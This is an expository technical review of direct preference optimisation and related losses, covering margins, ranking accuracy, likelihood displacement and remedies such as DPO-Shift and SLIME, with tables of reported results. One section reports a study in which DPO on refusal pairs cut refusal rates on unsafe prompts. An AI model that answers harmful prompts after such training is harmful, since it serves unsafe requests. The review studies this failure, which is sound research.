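Chen and colleagues measured likelihood ranking accuracy in a range of openly available models after preference training. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. They then worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share p of raters prefers the winner, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

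At the median setting of β, the four models examined this way fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ideal. Llama 2 7B Chat had the widest gap, ranking 40% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by summed probability against an ideal of 99%. Gemma 7B IT had the narrowest, ranking 54% correctly by the per-token average against an ideal of 73%. The summed scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because winning responses tend to be longer.

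The starting models also ranked responses poorly. Fine-tuning several of them on the winning responses alone barely helped, because that training contains no information about the losing ones.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three random seeds each. As the loss fell, DPO mostly widened the reward gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

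Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch on UltraFeedback. In almost half of the training pairs where DPO gave the winner the higher implicit reward, the winner still had the lower average log-probability. The reward ranking therefore barely predicted the likelihood ranking.

### When a pair changes order

If the reference policy favours the losing response by c in log-probability, the winning response leads by h − c under the trained model, so the trained model favours the winning response once h exceeds c. At h = c, the plain DPO loss is −log σ(βc), and the loss with a margin m is −log σ(βc − m).

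For the worked pair, a margin of 1 raises this threshold from 0.598 to 1.171, but it also raises the starting loss from 0.693 to 1.313. With or without the margin, the winner's probability relative to the loser's must grow by the same factor, e² (about 7.4), to reach the threshold.

With a margin, the winner becomes more probable than the loser sooner, because the gradient fades later. The last two columns of the table give the time to this flip, assuming the reward gap widens at a rate equal to the gradient weight. The middle columns assume unlimited data, with many judges comparing each pair. In that case, plain DPO's best policy makes the winner more probable only if the share of judges who prefer it exceeds σ(βc). A constant margin widens the fitted reward gaps, so a smaller majority is enough.

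| Loser's lead c | Majority needed, m = 0 | Majority needed, m = 1 | Time to flip, m = 0 | Time to flip, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 88% | 78% | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 152 | 59 |

The margin cuts the time by between a third and three-fifths, but a pair with a lead of 50 still takes about 200 times as long as the pair in the worked example.

### Would perfect training fix the order?

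Leads of that size are common. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a preference dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts and found a standard deviation of 47. They estimate that at β = 0.1, even the best RLHF policy would leave the loser at least as probable as the winner in 45.5% of pairs, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward.

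This estimate is hard to reconcile with the ideal accuracies of 97% to 99% that Chen and colleagues calculated for most of their models. If Yang and colleagues are right, much of the low ranking accuracy comes from the objective and not from a failure to optimise it.

Chen and colleagues measured the strength of preferences from rater votes. A unanimous vote implies an infinite gap, so they replaced 100% with a slightly lower share, which still produces a very large correction. Yang and colleagues instead used reward scores, in which the winner's average lead was only about 0.02, equivalent to 50.5% of judges preferring it. The true strength of preferences is probably somewhere between these two estimates. If the log-probability gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 47, and 75% of judges prefer the winner in each pair, the best policy would still misrank about 37% of pairs.

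DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when each pair has many judgements, whichever response that optimum favours. If each pair has only one label, DPO has no finite optimum, so it differs from RLHF even on pairs where RLHF's best policy favours the winner. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy favours the winner in every pair. Their condition establishes only whether that policy makes the winner more probable.

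### A margin for misranked pairs

Yang and colleagues propose a margin of γ · [1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)], which is larger when both responses are unlikely under the reference policy. Taken literally, the formula is unusable with whole-response probabilities, because it gives a margin of about 5 × 10¹⁷ for the worked pair at their chosen γ of 0.25. They presumably rescaled the probabilities in their experiments. Per-token averages, for example, would give a margin of 2.9.

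To test the method on bad starting points, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. At first, both DPO and the margin method increased the number of pairs in which the model still ranked the loser above the winner, but by less than before. Many pairs stayed in that state under DPO, while their share fell quickly with the margin. This is the most direct evidence that a margin can help to reverse wrong rankings.

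The margin also raised the length-controlled win rate by 8 to 12 points over DPO in these runs. Yang and colleagues' method still reached only 24.3% to 27.6% from the damaged starting models, compared with 34.0% from the ordinary one with the same judge, although they call it robust to a poor reference policy. The smaller training set may explain some of that drop.

The advantage over DPO was much smaller when training started from the ordinary model. With an earlier GPT-4 judge, the length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO, and the Arena-Hard win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO.

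Another of their baselines treats the two responses as equally likely under the reference policy whenever that policy favours the loser. This amounts to a margin of βc for each misranked pair, or 0.2 for the worked pair. The baseline won 23.9% of comparisons after length control, 10 percentage points below the proposed margin. Removing the reference policy's wrong preferences from the loss was therefore not enough to produce text as good as the proposed margin did.

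### Accuracy on held-out pairs

SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so its reward accuracy equals its per-token likelihood ranking accuracy. Meng and colleagues found that this accuracy kept rising on held-out pairs as γ grew, and that SimPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO.

With unlimited data, a constant margin does not change which of two isolated responses the reward favours. The gain must therefore come from how the margin redistributes training effort during one pass through a limited dataset. Longer training or a higher learning rate might produce some of the same gain.

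The evidence is weaker for DPO's implicit reward. A fixed margin didn't change held-out accuracy in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, and Guo and colleagues' margin raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on the other. SimPO's margin doesn't guarantee good rankings either, since SimPO models scored below 24% on the hard comparisons in Deng and colleagues' tests.

A margin is also unnecessary for wide separation. *SimPER* (2025) drops β and the margin, and raises the winner's inverse perplexity while lowering the loser's. Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. For the worked pair, it starts at 0.25 for the winner and 0.14 for the loser. On Mistral-7B, this method widened the likelihood gap between winners and losers more than SimPO did at any of the settings compared.

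Some errors arise because some pairs of responses are compared more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues simulated a one-parameter policy with three responses, whose true rewards were 1, 2 and 0. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 for each of the other pairs, that probability fell to 21%, the lowest of the three. IPO, which has a fixed target for the gap, produced the same error. A constant margin would not prevent it, because at the start of training it multiplies the gradient from every comparison by the same factor.

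Faulty labels also limit what ranking accuracy can measure. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), people agree with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time. A model that matched human judgement perfectly would therefore have mediocre accuracy on this dataset, and a method that raised accuracy much higher would partly be learning GPT-4's scoring habits. Removing pairs whose labels didn't match a separate reward model's ranking improved DPO's results on almost all benchmarks.

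### Better ranking without better writing

SimPO's accuracy kept rising with γ, but its length-controlled win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they weakened the reference policy's influence instead of adding a margin. They multiplied the reference term in DPO's loss by a factor λ and trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes at each of nine values from 0 to 2. With this factor, a misranked pair becomes correctly ranked at a loss of −log σ(λβc), so a smaller λ makes wrong rankings easier to correct.

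Accuracy and win rate rose together in models whose weights stayed near the starting point. When the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the gap too much damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. They tested this on only one small model, but a large γ in SimPO could plausibly have the same effect.

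*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares more recent methods, which train on an ordered list of responses instead of a single pair. All of them brought the models' rankings closer to the target order, but they did not always improve the models' writing. PL-DPO, which extends DPO to such lists, won only 48.6% of comparisons against its starting model when that model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

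### What γ contributes to SimPO

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways: it has no reference policy, it averages log-probabilities over the response's length, and it adds a margin. Its higher win rate is therefore not evidence for the margin alone. Meng and colleagues removed some of these features from SimPO and, in an appendix, added them to DPO. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
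|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Setting γ to 0 lowered SimPO's score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct. The drop on Mistral-Instruct is within the noise, as the raw win rates have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Mistral-Instruct also had much less margin to remove, because its target γ/β was 0.12, compared with 0.80 for Mistral-Base. Removing length averaging lowered the score far more on both models.

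The effects of these features also depend on each other. On Mistral-Base, DPO with length averaging but no margin nearly matched SimPO. Dropping the reference policy from that version, which gives SimPO with γ = 0, lowered the result by 4.2 points, and adding γ recovered the difference. On Mistral-Instruct, dropping the reference policy raised the result by 9.2 points, and adding the margin then made little further difference.

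The learning rate could also distort the comparison. Raising SimPO's learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ increased a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7%. If the runs with γ = 0 kept the learning rate chosen for the full method, the table may overstate the margin's contribution.

### Adding a margin to DPO

Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains nothing from a constant margin because the reference term already supplies a separate margin for each pair. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *RainbowPO*. After choosing the best β for DPO, they added a margin and found that performance fell steadily as they increased it, both with and without length averaging.

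Zhao, Winata and colleagues infer that γ in SimPO substitutes for the reference policy. In their account, it represents an imaginary policy that favours every winner over its loser by the same per-token ratio. This fits the Mistral-Base results, where γ recovered what SimPO had lost by dropping the reference policy. But the constant still depends on the preference label, as it does in AlphaDPO's similar account. Zhao, Winata and colleagues recommend blending the real reference policy with the constant, and report that the blend works better than either alone.

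The test somewhat favoured plain DPO. If β was already at its best value for plain DPO, adding a margin could easily push the model too far from its starting point. Retuning β for each margin would show whether DPO with a margin can match plain DPO at its best.

Other trials on DPO were slightly more favourable to margins. Chittepu and colleagues' fixed margin narrowly beat plain DPO in direct comparisons, though not in length-controlled win rate. Margins based on human grades in ODPO and HelpSteer2-Preference also produced differences that chance could explain.

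### Does wider contrast in the data do the same work?

A developer can also make winners and losers easier to separate by choosing pairs that differ more in quality. This changes the direction in which a pair moves the model, whereas a margin changes only the pair's weight in the gradient.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers contained 5.9 bold section headings on average. Plain DPO on pairs in which the winner had three headings and the loser two raised the average to 81.1. Training with the labels reversed lowered it from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1. Plain DPO thus went far beyond its training examples without a margin. On the equal pairs, a margin would have had no consistent difference in headings to amplify.

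For general quality, they built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and treated the larger model's answer as the winner. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, on each dataset. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose with the rating gap between winners and losers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

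They also prove a related result for a simple classifier trained on two imperfect teachers, one better than the other. Their loss gives every pair the same weight, as an extremely large margin would. Under mild conditions, the classifier improves with high probability, but only if training stops before it learns too many of the teachers' errors.

Wider gaps often come with better winners, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated them by scoring UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and building pairs to order. They started from the same Tülu model and averaged each result over three runs:

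| Change to the pairs | Gap in reward score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better winners, wide gap | About 3.5 in both | 24.3% to 33.0% |
| Better winners, narrow gap | About 1.4 in both | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Same winners, worse losers | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Same winners, much worse losers | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Improving the winning responses added 7 to 9 points, while widening the quality gap without changing the winners added about 1. Pan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If winners and losers are drawn independently from distributions π_w and π_l, DPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β). Replacing a poor loser with a worse one changes this ratio mainly for text unlike most winners, so it has little effect on good answers.

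Geng and colleagues consider the quality of the winners less important. In their tests, the benefit of better winners levelled off once the model writing them was about as capable as the model in training. Training on winners from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, paired with losers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, gave an average benchmark score of 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu dataset, which had better winners from much stronger models.

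The two studies may be compatible. Some of the low-quality winners in Pan and colleagues' data may have been worse than the starting model's own answers, and Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains with such winners. The choice of benchmark also matters. In Geng and colleagues' study, the length-controlled win rate was only 15.8% with winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.1% with winners from the 3-billion-parameter model.

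Neither team varied both the margin and the contrast. Fan and colleagues did vary γ on close and far-apart pairs, but they changed β at the same time, so it is still unclear whether a wide contrast makes a margin unnecessary. Better labels can have a larger effect than the margin had in the Mistral tests. When Meng and colleagues relabelled their Llama 3 data with a stronger reward model, plain DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%.

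## Why can the reward gap grow while the winning response becomes less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's log-probability falls by more. If training had lowered the log-probability of the worked pair's winner from −42 to −44 and that of its loser from −40 to −46, the log-ratio gap h would still be 4 and the loss still 0.513, but the model would be about one-seventh as likely to write the winner as before.

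Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls, and the winners' average log-probability falls with it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium made 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. The average log-probabilities were:

| Pass | Winner | Loser | Winner minus loser |
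|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Ordinary runs stop after a few passes over the data, so the likelihood of the winning responses has less time to fall. *ACPO* (2026) also reports the pattern in a model that handles both images and text, where plain DPO briefly raised the winning response's implicit reward and then lowered it for the rest of training.

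### One training step on one pair

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight σ(m − Δ). To a first approximation, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

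- Winner: C(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)
- Loser: C(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)
- Winner minus loser: C|g_w − g_l|²

The last quantity is never negative, so a small enough step always widens the gap. The other two can have either sign. The winning response becomes more likely only if g_w·g_l is less than |g_w|², and the losing response becomes less likely only if g_w·g_l is less than |g_l|². Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derive these conditions for DPO without a margin in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). They call the effect gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient.

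Suppose |g_w|² = 1, g_w·g_l = 1.2, |g_l|² = 2 and C = 1. The log-probability of the winning response then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and that of the losing response by 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the gap between them grows by 0.6 while both responses become less likely.

The winning response can become less likely only when the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's, because the dot product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Yuan and colleagues often found that the loser's gradient was longer. If the winner's gradient is much longer, both responses can become more likely, which is a problem when the model should never write the losing response.

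A margin enters these formulas only through C. At the start of training, a margin of 1 raises C by 46%, so the winner's log-probability changes by −0.29, the loser's by −1.17 and the gap by 0.88. The winner's log-probability still falls by a third of a unit for every unit that the gap gains. On a single pair, a margin doesn't cause or prevent this fall, but it prolongs the updates that produce it. With β = 0.1 and m = 1, the target for h is 10. If the gradients kept the proportions of this example, the winner would be 28 times less likely when h reached 10.

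Over a whole dataset, the margin can have some effect on whether winning responses become less likely, because it shifts weight towards pairs that the model already separates, and an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs.

### What length normalisation changes

Many preference losses use the same two gradients and differ only in the weights that multiply them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write these weights as d_w and d_l. When g_w·g_l is positive, the winner rises and the loser falls if

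g_w·g_l / |g_w|² < d_w/d_l < |g_l|² / g_w·g_l.

This range, called the disentanglement band, runs from 1.2 to 1.67 in the example. DPO's ratio is always 1, with or without a margin, so it lies below the band and the winning response becomes less likely. Reward calibration, the proposed remedy, rescales the two gradients during training to bring the ratio into the band. The reported benchmark results improve in several settings, but not all.

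SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length, so the ratio of the winner's gradient weight to the loser's is |y_l|/|y_w|, whatever the value of γ. If the loser has 30 tokens and the winner 20, the ratio is 1.5. This is inside the example's band, so SimPO would raise the winner's likelihood where DPO lowers it. With the lengths reversed, as in the worked pair, the ratio is 0.67 and the winner's likelihood falls faster than under DPO.

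The first arrangement is probably more typical in pairs like the example, since a longer response tends to have a larger gradient. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect length normalisation to help when the two lengths differ greatly. Normalisation does nothing for responses of equal length.

When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained on pairs of Reddit summaries, the held-out log-probabilities of both the winning and losing responses tended to fall under DPO and R-DPO. Under SimPO, the per-token averages of both fell. The winning response's log-probability rose consistently under methods with an extra term for its likelihood, such as SLiC-HF.

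### Why the two gradients line up

Winning and losing responses often share most of their words. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. In one version, the winning response was "Positive" and the losing response was "Negative". Other versions added the same words after each label, up to "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The winning response's log-probability rose only in the single-word version, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer.

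DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive", the correct label, and lowers it after "Negative". The model represents these two contexts almost identically, so the updates nearly cancel. A less likely token has a larger log-probability gradient, so if "sentiment" is less likely after "Negative", the downward update is stronger and the word loses probability in both responses. The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" themselves pointed in opposite directions, as they should, but a long shared ending outweighed them.

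Razin and colleagues found that winners can fall even without shared words. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
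|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

The Yes-over-No result is harmless because the variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. Training a model to say No instead of Never and getting Yes is not harmless, because Yes has the opposite meaning.

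Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the model's word vectors are arranged. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of an internal state with that word's vector. DPO moves the state along the winner's vector minus the loser's, so the words most aligned with that difference gain the most. Suppose the winner is No, with vector (−1, 1), the loser is Never, with vector (−2, 0), and a third word, Yes, has vector (1, 1), where the first number stands for agreement and the second for plainness. The difference between No and Never is (1, 1). Adding it to the state raises the score of Yes by 2, leaves No unchanged and lowers Never by 2. No's lead over Never grows by 2, but Yes gains 2 on No and 4 on Never.

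Yuan and colleagues also prove that a single-word winning response must become more likely, but their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and leaves the model's internal state fixed. That assumption excludes this mechanism.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then looked at safety training. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each, and labelled refusals as better than other answers. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the winner. After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training should have made both models refuse more often. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

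In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", widening the reward gap between two similar answers moved probability to answers unlike either, in this case harmful ones.

To find such pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over each response, giving vectors S_w and S_l, and compute

S_w·S_l − |S_w|².

This score has the same form as the first-order change in the winning response's likelihood, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall. In DPO runs on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the likelihood of the winning responses fell further in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall.

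Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term for the winning response's likelihood also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter has to discard most of the pairs, because keeping much more than 15% of them brought the problem back.

A constant margin increases the gradient weight on a pair of near-identical refusals as much as on any other pair with the same reward gap. ODPO's logarithmic offset gives pairs with close scores almost no weight, so it might reduce the damage, but Razin and colleagues did not test it. Two answers with close scores also need not be similar in the sense that matters here.

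### When a falling winner matters

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, and they suspect it often is in general instruction-following. A winner that the model sampled may be only the better of two mediocre answers. A fall in the winner's probability is more worrying when the winner is close to ideal, such as a human demonstration or a correct proof. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

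Probability can also collect on whatever is already most likely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of a word in the losing response raises the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If four possible next words have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the last belongs to the losing response, one large step (of size 1) changes them to 88.7%, 8.7%, 2.6% and 0.02%. Almost all of the first word's gain comes from the second and third words, whose probabilities fall by nearly half. If the winning response uses either of those words, it becomes less likely too.

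Over many steps, this can make a model produce mostly common words and phrases. The effect is weaker when the model might well have written the losing responses, as it does when it generates its own training pairs.

### DPO-Shift: a weaker push on the loser

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the loser's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1. With r_w and r_l as the two implicit rewards, the loss is

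−log σ(r_w − f · r_l).

This makes d_w/d_l equal to 1/f. In the example, f = 0.8 gives a ratio of 1.25, just inside the band. The winner now rises by 0.04 and the loser falls by 0.4, so the gap grows by 0.44 instead of 0.6. With f = 0.5, the ratio is 2, above the band. The winner rises by 0.4, but the loser also rises, by 0.2, so the gap grows by only 0.2.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove the general version of this trade-off. Compared with DPO, one step changes the winner's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · g_w·g_l. This helps the winner if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, but the reward gap is usually smaller.

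The DPO-Shift loss can also be written as −log σ(Δ − m) with m = −(1 − f) · r_l, so it is DPO with a margin that grows as the losing response's reward r_l falls. In the worked pair r_l is −0.3, so f = 0.8 gives a margin of 0.06. Unlike a fixed margin, this one changes the balance between the gradients on the winning and losing responses, because the gradient also flows through the margin and cancels part of the downward push on r_l.

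The factor also makes the loss change when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. If both drop by 100, the bracket in DPO does not change. With f = 0.95, the bracket shrinks by 5β, so the loss goes up. With f = 1.05, it grows by 5β, so the model can lower the loss by making both responses less likely. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. Any factor other than 1 also means that the term β log Z(x) no longer cancels, so the loss can no longer be derived from the KL-penalised objective.

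On held-out winners, a model trained with f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The geometric mean of the winners' token probabilities was thus about 22% instead of 5%. The effect on generated text was smaller. GPT-4o's average MT-bench marks were:

| Factor f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
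| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The best fixed factor raised the MT-bench score by 0.2 for Llama and not at all for Qwen, although increasing f gradually from 0.95 to 1 took Qwen to 7.04. These differences could be noise. DPO-Shift won more clearly in direct comparisons at factors near 1, but the judge saw the dataset's winning answer and had to consider which response was closer to it. This criterion favours a method designed to keep winning responses likely. At f = 0.95, perplexity differed greatly but neither model's MT-bench score improved, which suggests that much of the displacement in these runs was benign.

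### SLIME: an anchor for the winner

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference policy and add up three terms. With a_w and a_l as the average log-probabilities per token and u = a_w − a_l, they are:

- **Anchor:** −0.1 · a_w, which always pushes the winner up.
- **Stabiliser:** 0.1 times the average, over the loser's tokens, of softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, where p is the token's probability and softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z). This penalises very unlikely tokens.
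- **Margin:** max(0, 1.5 − u) · σ(−2.5(u − 1)), which pushes the two responses apart until u reaches 1.5.

The anchor raises d_w without changing d_l. In the example, when d_w goes from 1 to 1.3, the winning response rises by 0.1 and the losing response falls by 0.44. The stabiliser is meant to keep training from erasing the good grammar and sound reasoning that losing responses contain plenty of. Before being multiplied by 0.1, its penalty is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 29% and 21 for a token with a probability of 1%.

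Like SLiC-HF's hinge, the margin term stops completely once a pair reaches its target, but the anchor keeps raising the winner's probability and the stabiliser keeps supporting the loser's. The target is high because a u of 1.5 requires the winner's typical token to be 4.5 times as probable as the loser's, while SimPO's published settings require at most 2.2 times.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training:

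| Model | Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

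SLIME scores clearly highest on MT-bench. On Arena-Hard, its differences from DPO are within or close to the margins of error, and it scores lower than DPO on Llama. Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's collapse on Gemma as evidence that margin losses make models "unlearn" good responses. But they don't report log-probabilities for the winning responses, so we can't tell from the table whether displacement was the cause. They also used the same SimPO configuration for all three models, so a poor setting for Gemma could explain the score of 0.7.

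Removing one term at a time on Gemma suggests that the anchor matters most. Without it, the MT-bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Removing the stabiliser gave 5.74, and removing the hard limit at 1.5 gave 5.90, the smallest drop. The method's main drawback is its seven settings. In the one sweep reported, changing the stabiliser's exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score by half a point.

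*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) provides more direct evidence that an anchor keeps the winner's reward steady. In one configuration of length-normalised DPO with an anchor, the winner's reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while the loser's fell to −14.2. However, the study has no matching run without the anchor. It also cites a 2026 test by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons, so keeping the winner's reward steady may not be enough to produce a better model.

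### The risks of dropping the reference policy

DPO's reference policy does not stop the winner from becoming less likely either. Its log-probabilities are constants, so on a given pair they affect the size of a step but not its direction. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective, which applies the KL penalty only to the responses in the dataset. They also prove that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal policy for that objective cuts the probabilities of both the winner and the loser to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference values. DPO does not necessarily reach such a policy, but its loss does not favour the intended objective over the flawed one.

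SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides β by the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the winning response falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which is meant to counteract further decline. In reported experiments, SquaredPO had less displacement than DPO and achieved similar benchmark results.

The reference policy affects when the gradient from a pair shrinks. Because SimPO has no reference policy, it depends more on a small learning rate. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that a SimPO-like loss follows from an objective that rewards randomness (entropy) in the policy instead of closeness to a reference. The derivation does not include length normalisation or γ, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions.

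One experiment used SimPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, every run over-optimised, for γ from 0 to 2. Log-probabilities fell drastically, and a larger γ made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO trained well with γ between 0 and 1. These results fit the single-pair analysis. The fall occurs even at γ = 0, so the margin does not cause it, but a larger margin sustains the gradient that produces it. This may also help explain why SimPO's win rate eventually drops as γ grows.

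Çağatan and Akgün also tried the entropy objective in online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own new responses. A KL penalty pulls the policy back as it drifts from the reference, but an entropy bonus increases as the policy's responses become less likely, so it does not counter this drift. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six bonus sizes, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while KL-penalised training was stable at 10⁻⁶. They ran each setting only once, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more stable than the 2.8-billion one, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

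They suggest that SimPO avoids this instability because its fixed dataset and its margin partly replace the reference policy. In a DPO run on the same summaries, the reference policy's log-probability gap between winner and loser, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range, so it behaved much like a constant. However, these averages don't show how the gap differs between individual pairs, and a constant margin cannot reproduce those differences.
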